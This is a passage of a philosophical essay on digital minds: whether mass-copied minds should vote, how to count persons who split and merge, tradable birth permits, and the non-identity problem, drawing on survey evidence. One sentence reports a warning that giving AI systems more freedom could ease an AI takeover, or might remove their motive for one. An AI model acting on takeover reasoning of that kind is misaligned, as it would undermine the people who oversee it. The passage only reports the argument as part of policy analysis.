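However, an 18-year wait could feel much longer to a digital mind. Shulman and Bostrom think that such minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human ones. At 1,000 times human speed, a mind would live through 18,000 subjective years before it could vote. Other minds might be erased before they could vote, since there could be economic pressure to reuse their hardware for newer ones. Measuring the wait in subjective time would help the fast minds, but it would also let Vera run her copies quickly and have them ready to vote within a week.

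### How many people is a copied mind?

Whether the copies have a complaint depends on my assumption so far that each one is a separate person. If Vera's copies are all one person, giving them one vote does not deprive anyone of a full vote. Bostrom and Shulman observe that we hold people responsible for what they did long ago, and that two copies of a mind could be more alike than a person and her much younger self. They suggest that related copies might share some rights and responsibilities, such as those concerning intellectual property or reputation. Votes are harder to share because people need them most when they disagree.

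In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that the rule of one person, one vote assumes that people are separate and easy to count. They build on John Rawls's view that someone is a full member of society if she has a sense of justice and can form and pursue her own idea of a good life. They don't think any current AI system meets this standard, but they think a future one could. If it could also split into many copies and merge them again, there might be no clear answer to how many persons it was.

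Imagine a digital mind called Iris who runs as one program on Monday. On Tuesday, election day, she runs as 40,001 programs. On Wednesday the programs merge into one that remembers everything each of them did. An official who counts running programs on election day would give Iris 40,001 votes, while an official who counts the minds left on Wednesday would give her one vote. An official who tries to count separate points of view has to decide how much two copies can diverge in a day.

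Participants in *Futures with Digital Minds* raised similar problems about copies that run only now and then and minds that move between machines. A state could require a mind to run separately for a year before it counts as another voter. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, as any voting age is. It would stop Iris from gaining votes by splitting for a day, but it would also give her a reason not to merge with a copy that had already qualified.

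Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think these difficulties would excuse us from recognising artificial persons, but they also reject simply giving such persons the same rights as humans, because their lives would be so different from ours. They ask whether the two groups should share a constitution or live more like separate peoples that recognise each other. Separate electorates would protect Marta, since no copy would vote in her elections. But both groups would still need land and electricity. If they divided these by population, the dispute over how many persons there are would start again, and if they divided them equally between the groups, each member of the larger group would get less.

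### When digital minds might ask for the vote

*Futures with Digital Minds* asked experts to suppose that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040. Their median estimate was a 70 percent chance that, ten years later, at least 10,000 digital minds would be consistently claiming civil rights, such as self-ownership, legal personhood or the vote. The median estimate for claims to legal protection from harm was 80 percent.

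The experts expected less sympathy from humans. Their median forecast was that 30 percent of citizens would support civil rights for digital minds, compared with 50 percent for basic protection from harm. If they are right, many digital minds could ask for civil rights that most human voters would not support.

The survey grouped voting with other rights, so these figures are not about voting alone. The 67 participants probably included too many people who consider digital minds important. Some participants pointed out that 10,000 could be a tiny part of the whole population, and that companies might train digital minds not to ask for rights. If someone had trained Vera's copies not to ask for a vote, we could infer little from their silence about whether they had a claim to one.

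Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that a dozen US states have considered bills since 2022 that would deny AI systems legal personhood. Such a law could stop Vera's copies from diluting Marta's political weight. It would wrong no AI system as long as none had a claim to personhood, but if some later did, it would exclude them without considering their case. The *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which a range of political and civil organisations have endorsed, also opposes designing AI systems that deserve personhood. Following it would avoid wronging Vera's copies, because they would never exist, but it could prevent Marta and Joel from creating even one mind each.

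Refusing rights to minds that already exist could be dangerous for humans as well as unfair. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that giving AI systems more freedom could make it easier for them to take over, but adds that it could also give them less reason to try, since they could pursue their goals openly. Voting would be one way for them to do so.

### Voters who are not yet born

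Suppose a law that gives every copy a vote passes in 2050. Marta is alive at the time and would have been the same person if the law had failed, so she can say that it reduced her political weight. A child already conceived when the law passed can say the same once she is old enough to vote. For about 18 years, nearly every voter born in the country can make this complaint.

Fewer people born later can complain that the copies diluted their vote, because the copies affect which jobs people take, where they live and whom they meet, and therefore which children are born. Theo, who is born in 2080, would probably never have existed if the law had failed, so he cannot say that his vote would have carried more weight without it.

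Shulman and Bostrom make a similar point about creating digital minds with such strong claims to resources that humans would lose out. On a strict person-affecting view, we would presumably have no duty to avoid this if those humans were born later and owed their existence to the choice. They add that most people would reject this view because it would also give us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations.

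Theo has a better complaint against the lawmakers of his own time. If the legislature lets Vera's heirs add another 200,000 copies in 2100, it reduces the weight of a vote he already has. He is then in the same position as Marta was in 2050. Complaining about the copies that already vote is harder, because the state could restore his weight only by reducing theirs. He might still object to the law of 2050 if Kumar is right that lawmakers can owe something to future citizens, whoever they turn out to be.

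A copy with only a fraction of a vote faces a similar problem. Suppose the legislature would have banned copying unless copies had to share their creator's vote. The copy then owes its existence to the rule that gives it 1/200,001 of a vote. If its life is worth living, it can't say that adopting the rule made it worse off.

But the copy will still exist at the next election, when the state could give it a full vote without changing who exists. If the state refuses, the copy is worse off than it would have been, so it has an ordinary complaint. If the state gives all the copies full votes, Vera's bloc gets its 200,000 votes, and Marta has a complaint instead.

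## Equal birth permits: separating unfair access from the make-up of the population

A bond keeps poor people from creating minds and also gives the rich more influence over which minds exist. Because these effects occur together, someone who dislikes the bond may not know which one is the problem. The economist Kenneth Boulding's 1964 proposal about human children helps to separate them. He suggested giving every young woman the same allowance of births and letting her sell any part she did not want. Everyone would start with equal permission to have children, but the rich might still have more.

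### Boulding's certificates

De la Croix and Gosseries (2006) quote Boulding's proposal at length in *Population Policy through Tradable Procreation Entitlements*. Boulding was worried about overpopulation and proposed giving each girl, as she reached adulthood, a certificate for however many children would keep the population steady, perhaps 2.2. The certificates would be divided into units called "deci-children", and a woman would need ten for each legal birth. With 22 units, she could have two children and sell the other two units, or get eight more and have a third child. Boulding expected that "the rich and the philoprogenitive" (those fond of having children) would buy units from "the poor, the nuns, the maiden aunts".

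He admitted that the idea mostly amused people, but he thought it would limit the population with little coercion. He also thought it would gradually make incomes more equal, because the rich would spend their money on permits and children, while the poor would have fewer children and more money. If the price rose very high, he would add grants for poor people who deserved to have children. Someone would then have to decide who deserved them, as the village councils did in Württemberg.

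David Heer suggested in 1975 that the government should also buy permits, to offset immigration and births without a permit. He wanted a mother whose child died before the age of 18 to get enough units to have another child. Herman Daly preferred to issue permits at birth and let people leave them to others in their wills, so that the parents of a girl who died young could use hers. Both wanted to protect parents who lost a child. These parents were often poor, so a simple equal allowance would have been worth less to the poor than to the rich.

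In *The Economics of the Steady State*, Daly (1974) combined the permits with a minimum income and caps on income and wealth. He thought that the more vital the things people have to buy, the more urgent it is to limit inequality between buyers and sellers. He later argued that any unfairness in the permit scheme would come from existing injustices.

### Who pays whom

De la Croix and Gosseries built a model to find out whether trading permits would really help the poor. It has skilled and unskilled parents, who care about their own consumption, how many children they have, and each child's chance of becoming skilled. That chance depends on how much they spend on education. A parent can consume

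c = w(1 − φn) − en + p(ν − n)

Here w is what the parent could earn by working full time, φ is the share of working time each child takes up, n is the number of children, and e is the education spending per child. The last term comes from the permits. Every parent gets ν of them free, and p is the price of one. A parent with fewer than ν children can sell the spare permits, and a parent with more has to buy the extra ones. The price settles at the level where parents have ν children on average.

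Without permits, skilled parents have fewer children, because each child costs them more in lost earnings, and they spend more on educating each one. A permit adds the same amount to the cost of every child, which matters far more to the poor. De la Croix and Gosseries estimate that a child takes up about 4 percent of a parent's time. A parent who could earn $2,000 a year therefore gives up $80, and one who could earn $40,000 gives up $1,600. A permit price of $56, on the same yearly scale, raises the poorer parent's cost by 70 percent and the richer parent's by 3.5 percent.

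The price of a permit determines whether money flows from poor to rich or from rich to poor. Suppose every couple gets two permits. If permits are cheap, a poor couple may still have three children and a rich couple one, so the poor couple has to buy a permit from the rich one. If permits are expensive enough, the poor couple may have one child and sell its spare permit to a rich couple that has three. Trading benefits the poor as Boulding expected only in this second case.

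To see which case is more likely, de la Croix and Gosseries fitted the model to data from 158 countries and let the countries trade permits with each other. When the target was 1.2 children per person, down from the average of 1.38, permits cost about $21 and trading moved money towards richer countries. When the target was 1, permits cost about $56 and the money went to poorer countries instead, with the direction changing at around $45. Poor countries gained more than rich ones under both targets because having fewer children left people more time to work, but they would have gained this without any trading. Since governments rarely make drastic changes, de la Croix and Gosseries think a real scheme with equal allowances could easily end up with the cheap permits that favour the rich.

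The poor make money from the trade only when they have fewer children than the rich, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that permits would both be fair to the poor and prevent the rich from dominating the next generation. The model also measures income rather than how well people's lives go. A woman who wanted two children and sold a permit to pay her rent has more money, but she may feel the loss as badly as the Swedish women who could not afford fertility treatment.

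Because the permits make each child more expensive, parents have fewer children and spend more on educating each one. Under the stricter target, education spending rose in all the poor countries. A policy that encouraged births would have the opposite effect, so de la Croix and Gosseries suggest combining it with subsidies for schooling.

### Should people be able to sell their permits?

The economist James Tobin thought that people should share some goods equally even if their incomes differ. According to Dimand (2003), Tobin wanted in *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality* to give the poor cash and leave most prices to the market, but to distribute goods essential to life equally and outside the market. Tobin briefly discussed birth permits in 1970, and de la Croix and Gosseries read him as implying that letting people trade the permits would increase inequality.

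Permission to create a mind does not clearly belong on Tobin's list, since nobody needs it to stay alive and a poor person might prefer the money. But people who have enough to live on lose less from a ban on selling permits, and they are less likely to sell out of desperation if selling is allowed. Tobin's cash payments and Daly's minimum income would therefore help whether or not people could sell their permits.

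The political philosopher Michael Sandel (2013) compares a market in birth permits with a fixed limit of one child per couple. He says economists would normally prefer the market, because buyers and sellers both gain and a couple who do not trade can still have their one child. Sandel objects that when people are very unequal, the market makes children something of a luxury good. He also objects that a couple who want a second child must persuade another couple to give up their chance to have a child, and he asks whether parents who had done this might be tempted to hide it from the child. He thinks the market would corrupt parenthood in a way that a fixed limit, though odious, would not.

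The usual reply is that the sellers get paid. Fu (2012), in *Sell Your Childbearing Quota to Me, Please*, proposed letting Chinese families trade their birth quotas, partly because it would help the sellers live better. At the time, rich couples could already have an extra child by paying a fine, which Sandel reports was as high as 200,000 yuan in major cities. The fine went to the state, whereas the payment for a permit would go to another family.

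Equal permits also have an advantage over the bond. If Joel posts a $200,000 bond, Marta gets nothing for being shut out. If each of them had a permit, he would have to pay her for hers, and she could refuse to sell.

Payment does not answer Sandel's worry about what the trade does to parents, but it is hard to see why payment should make transferring a permit wrong. Few people would object if a nun gave her permit to a brother who wanted a large family. According to *If you may do it for free, you may for money*, if something is fine to do for nothing, doing it for money does not make it wrong. Sandel could reply that the nun's gift expresses love for her brother and a sale to a stranger does not. That is true, but people can sell things without treating them as mere merchandise. Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition* gives the example of religious people who buy and sell Bibles and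 adds that even a bad way of valuing something may not be enough reason to ban its sale.

The fairness objection to selling permits seems stronger than the corruption objection. Sandel himself notes that a desperately poor person who sells may not be doing so truly voluntarily. If Marta sells her permit because she needs the money for housing, she has a complaint, but it is mainly about her poverty, and banning the sale would leave her homeless.

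### A tenth of a permit each

Boulding's allowance was large enough for every woman to have two children without buying anything. Permits for digital minds might be much scarcer. Suppose the country has room for only 100 new minds and 1,000 people, including Marta and Joel, each want to create one. An equal division gives each person a tenth of a permit.

If a whole permit costs $50,000, Marta needs $45,000 to buy the other nine-tenths, and she has only $30,000. She can sell her tenth for $5,000, but she still cannot create a mind. Even with equal shares, access still depends on wealth, though people who are excluded receive some compensation.

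A lottery for 100 whole permits would give everyone a one-in-ten chance instead. But if the winners could sell, many of the permits would probably go to the people who would have got them under the bond. Marta could not complain if she had won and chosen to take the $50,000, but someone who thinks the rich should not choose most of the new minds would still object. To keep the rich from buying up the permits, the state would have to forbid resale. Sandel makes a similar suggestion about seats at congressional hearings, where lobbyists pay people to queue for them. He thinks a lottery with non-transferable tickets may suit the ideal of equal citizenship better than queuing or paying.

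Under a ban on resale, some winners would barely care about the mind they created, while losers who would have loved one went without. A market would not reliably solve this. Joel, who has $2 million, might pay $60,000 on a whim, while Marta would offer only $30,000, which is nearly everything she has.

### Changing one thing at a time

The lottery makes it possible to test what someone dislikes about the bond. Suppose there are two popular designs. A "calm" mind has a life worth 80, on the scale used for Ada's and Ben's minds. A "driven" mind, built to work hard, has a life worth 50. If the state holds a lottery and forbids resale, the winners create 50 of each. Exactly 100 of the 1,000 applicants can afford the bond, so under the bond each of them would create one mind. There are then four possibilities:

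| | Same minds as in the lottery | Different minds |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal access** | Everyone has a one-in-ten chance, and the winners create 50 calm and 50 driven minds. Neither objection applies. | Everyone has a one-in-ten chance, but an advertising campaign leads the winners to create 10 calm and 90 driven minds. Only the make-up objection can apply. |
| **Unequal access** | Only the rich may create, but they happen to run the same 100 files. Only the fairness objection applies. | Only the rich may create, and they create 10 calm and 90 driven minds. Both objections can apply. |

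Someone who objects to the bond can ask whether they would still object if the rich ran exactly the same files as the lottery winners would and looked after them equally well. If so, they think the bond is unfair to the 900 people who had no chance. They can't be objecting to the population, because it would be the same either way.

They can also ask whether they would still object to 90 driven minds if a fair lottery had given everyone an equal chance to create minds. The losers of such a lottery have no complaint about access, so anyone who still objects is objecting to the make-up of the population and would have the same reason to worry about the advertising campaign.

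Many people would probably answer yes to both questions. The two objections are compatible, but they call for different remedies. A lottery would satisfy the 900 but might do nothing about the driven minds. If building driven minds were banned instead, that would address the make-up of the population, but the poor would still be shut out.

Boulding's permits are harder to classify as a problem of access or of the population's make-up. If everyone gets a whole permit, they all have equal access to a first mind, and money affects only who gets a second one. The rich may still create most of the minds if enough people sell their permits. As long as the sellers were not desperate, a complaint about that result would mostly be about the population's make-up. If everyone gets only a tenth of a permit, access is unequal too, because people must buy the rest before they can create even one mind.

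### Who could complain about the mix?

It is harder to find a victim for the make-up objection. Existing people may have a complaint if the driven minds vote as a bloc or take their jobs, but that complaint would be about their votes or wages. It would be resolved if the minds voted independently or did different work, even if all 100 were driven.

Culture is a better example. Suppose Marta belongs to a community of 40,000 people who speak a minority language, and the rich create only minds that speak the majority language. Her language may slowly disappear from public life. De la Croix and Gosseries mention the survival of an endangered culture as one reason governments try to raise birth rates. Marta would lose something important, but it is doubtful that anyone owes her more speakers of her language. A couple who speak it do not wrong her by staying childless. She has a stronger case if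 the bond prevented speakers from creating minds of their own, but that is the fairness objection again, with more at stake.

The new minds could also have a complaint if the mix is bad for them. Suppose ten calm minds would exist under either the lottery or the bond. Under the lottery they would have 40 others like themselves for company. Under the bond they have only each other, they are lonely, and each of their lives is worth 70 instead of 80. The bond has harmed these ten in the ordinary sense, because they would exist either way and are worse off under it. Whether it has also wronged them depends on whether they had a claim to company.

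The 40 extra driven minds cannot say anything similar. Like Ben's mind, they would not exist without the bond, and their lives are worth living.

When a poor couple sells a permit to a rich couple, the rich couple has a different child from the one the poor couple would have had. Talking about averages can obscure this, as in Daly's argument that permits would lead the rich to have more children and the poor to have fewer, which is better for children because they are more likely to be born rich. The children who benefit from the sale are the ones the poor couple already have, because the money makes their family richer. Similarly, the finding that permits raise average spending on education does not show how many particular children gained, because the average can rise partly because different children exist.

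### Worse, but worse for no one

If the mix wrongs neither existing people nor the new minds, the objection to it may be impersonal. The 100 minds in the lottery have lives worth 6,500 in total (50 × 80 plus 50 × 50). With 10 calm and 90 driven minds, the total is 5,300, leaving aside the loneliness, which is 1,200 less even though no mind has less than it could have had.

Parfit thought such a loss could matter just as much as one that falls on particular people. He called this the No-Difference View. Suppose another law left the lottery's results alone but forced 40 of the calm minds onto bad hardware, so their lives were worth 50 instead of 80. That would also be a loss of 1,200, so on the No-Difference View the two laws are equally bad, other things being equal, although only the hardware law has victims.

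One of Parfit's reasons was a case he called Depletion. A society can conserve its resources, or it can use them up, so that people live better for a while and much worse later. The choice affects who meets whom, so after 200 years the people alive under one policy would be entirely different from those alive under the other. Depletion is therefore not worse for those who live badly after it, but most people still think choosing it would be wrong.

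On a strict person-affecting view, Depletion is the better choice, because it benefits people now and makes no later person worse off. The 1,200 units missing under the bond do not matter either. *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?* (Doolabh, Caviola and colleagues, 2019) cites Rebecca Bennett as one supporter of this view. She explains the opposite intuition as a preference, not a moral judgment, so someone who would like there to be more calm minds is expressing a taste about the future. This is plausible for calm and driven minds, but it is much harder to accept for Depletion, where later people's lives could be far worse than the lives others would have had.

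Jeff McMahan takes a middle position, on which impersonal losses matter but losses to particular people matter more. If impersonal losses counted half as much, losing the 1,200 units would be as bad as taking 30 units from each of 20 minds that would exist anyway. His view fits the common feeling that the hardware law is worse but the mix still matters. It is hard to say how much less an impersonal loss should count, and McMahan's position does not imply a figure.

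Even if the No-Difference View is right, it does not always count against a wealth gate. Suppose rich people can afford better designers, so that the minds they create have lives worth 90. The gate would then produce the better population, and Parfit's view would give the lawmakers an impersonal reason to keep it. The 900 people shut out would still have the same complaint about fairness.

If the minds that rich people create are as happy as the minds others would have created, Parfit's view gives no reason to prefer either population. Narveson imagined a small, hardy population struggling against the elements and a world of thriving cities, and thought the two would be equally desirable if their people were equally happy. Someone who dislikes a future full of minds that share rich people's tastes would have to argue that variety is valuable even if it makes no one's life better. That may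 be true, but it is a different claim from Parfit's, and it would not show that anyone is wronged either.

### Asking people about non-identity

Doolabh and colleagues surveyed readers of the online magazine Aeon to find out whether other people share the philosophers' concern with who would have existed. They recruited respondents in January 2017, and 763 completed the survey. Half had graduate degrees and 47 percent had studied philosophy at university, but 80 percent had never read about the non-identity problem.

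The main question was about the Zika virus, which can cause severe brain abnormalities in a baby if the mother is infected while pregnant. Participants could fund mosquito repellent, which would protect children who were going to exist anyway, or contraception, which would let women delay pregnancy and have different children later. The survey described the two as equally effective. At first, 52 percent preferred repellent, 37 percent preferred contraception and 11 percent had no preference. The researchers then explained the non-identity problem and asked again. On a scale from 1 (strongly for contraception) to 7 (strongly for repellent), the average moved from 4.26 to 4.40. This small change came mostly from people who had preferred contraception and now had no preference. Because everyone read the explanation, the survey cannot show how many would have changed their answers just from being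 asked twice.

The participants' own reasons are more informative. After the explanation, 135 of them mentioned non-identity in their reasons. Of these, 116 said it had not influenced them, 5 said it had influenced them somewhat, and 14 said it had been decisive. The most common reason for preferring repellent was that contraception would limit people's reproductive freedom, even though it was voluntary. Some participants thought that one option would work better, although they had been told that neither would. In an earlier and smaller survey by the same group, 65 percent preferred mosquito control and 28 percent contraception, and explaining the non-identity problem made no significant difference.

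These answers seem to favour the No-Difference View, and Doolabh and colleagues count the 116 as holding it. But someone can ignore non-identity for opposite reasons. Parfit thought Depletion was wrong even though he accepted that it harms no one in the ordinary sense, while other people may think it is wrong because they believe it does harm someone.

Many participants appear to have been in the second group. When asked about Depletion, 81 percent seemed to think it can harm future people who would not otherwise have existed. Participants agreed even more strongly that future generations could blame us than that the choice would be wrong. In the case of the fourteen-year-old girl who has a child, 47 percent seemed to think she could harm a child who would not otherwise have existed, and participants were evenly divided on whether she had done wrong. Perhaps they had a broader idea of harm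 than the comparative one, or had not followed the explanation. They may also have understood "future generations" to mean whoever lives then, just as "her child" can mean any child the girl might have had.

People can raise the make-up objection with or without claiming that there is a victim. One person might oppose the bond's 90 driven minds because they think the outcome is worse overall, while another might think those minds have been harmed. Both might tick the same box in a survey, so counting the boxes would not show how many of them thought anyone had been wronged.

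The participants were also cautious about acting on their views of which children should exist. In one question, a couple having fertility treatment could choose between two embryos, and a test could show whether one would have a disability. On average, 41 percent chose the most popular answer, which was to tell the couple about the test. Another 26 percent would test the embryos and advise the couple against implanting an affected one.

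*Zika, contraception and the non‐identity problem*, which reports the earlier survey, suggests that public intuitions can lead philosophers to re-examine their reasoning. That is reasonable, particularly when people still hold those intuitions after a clear explanation. But even a unanimous survey would not determine whether a mind has a claim, so the driven minds would keep any claim they have even if a large majority felt no sympathy for them.
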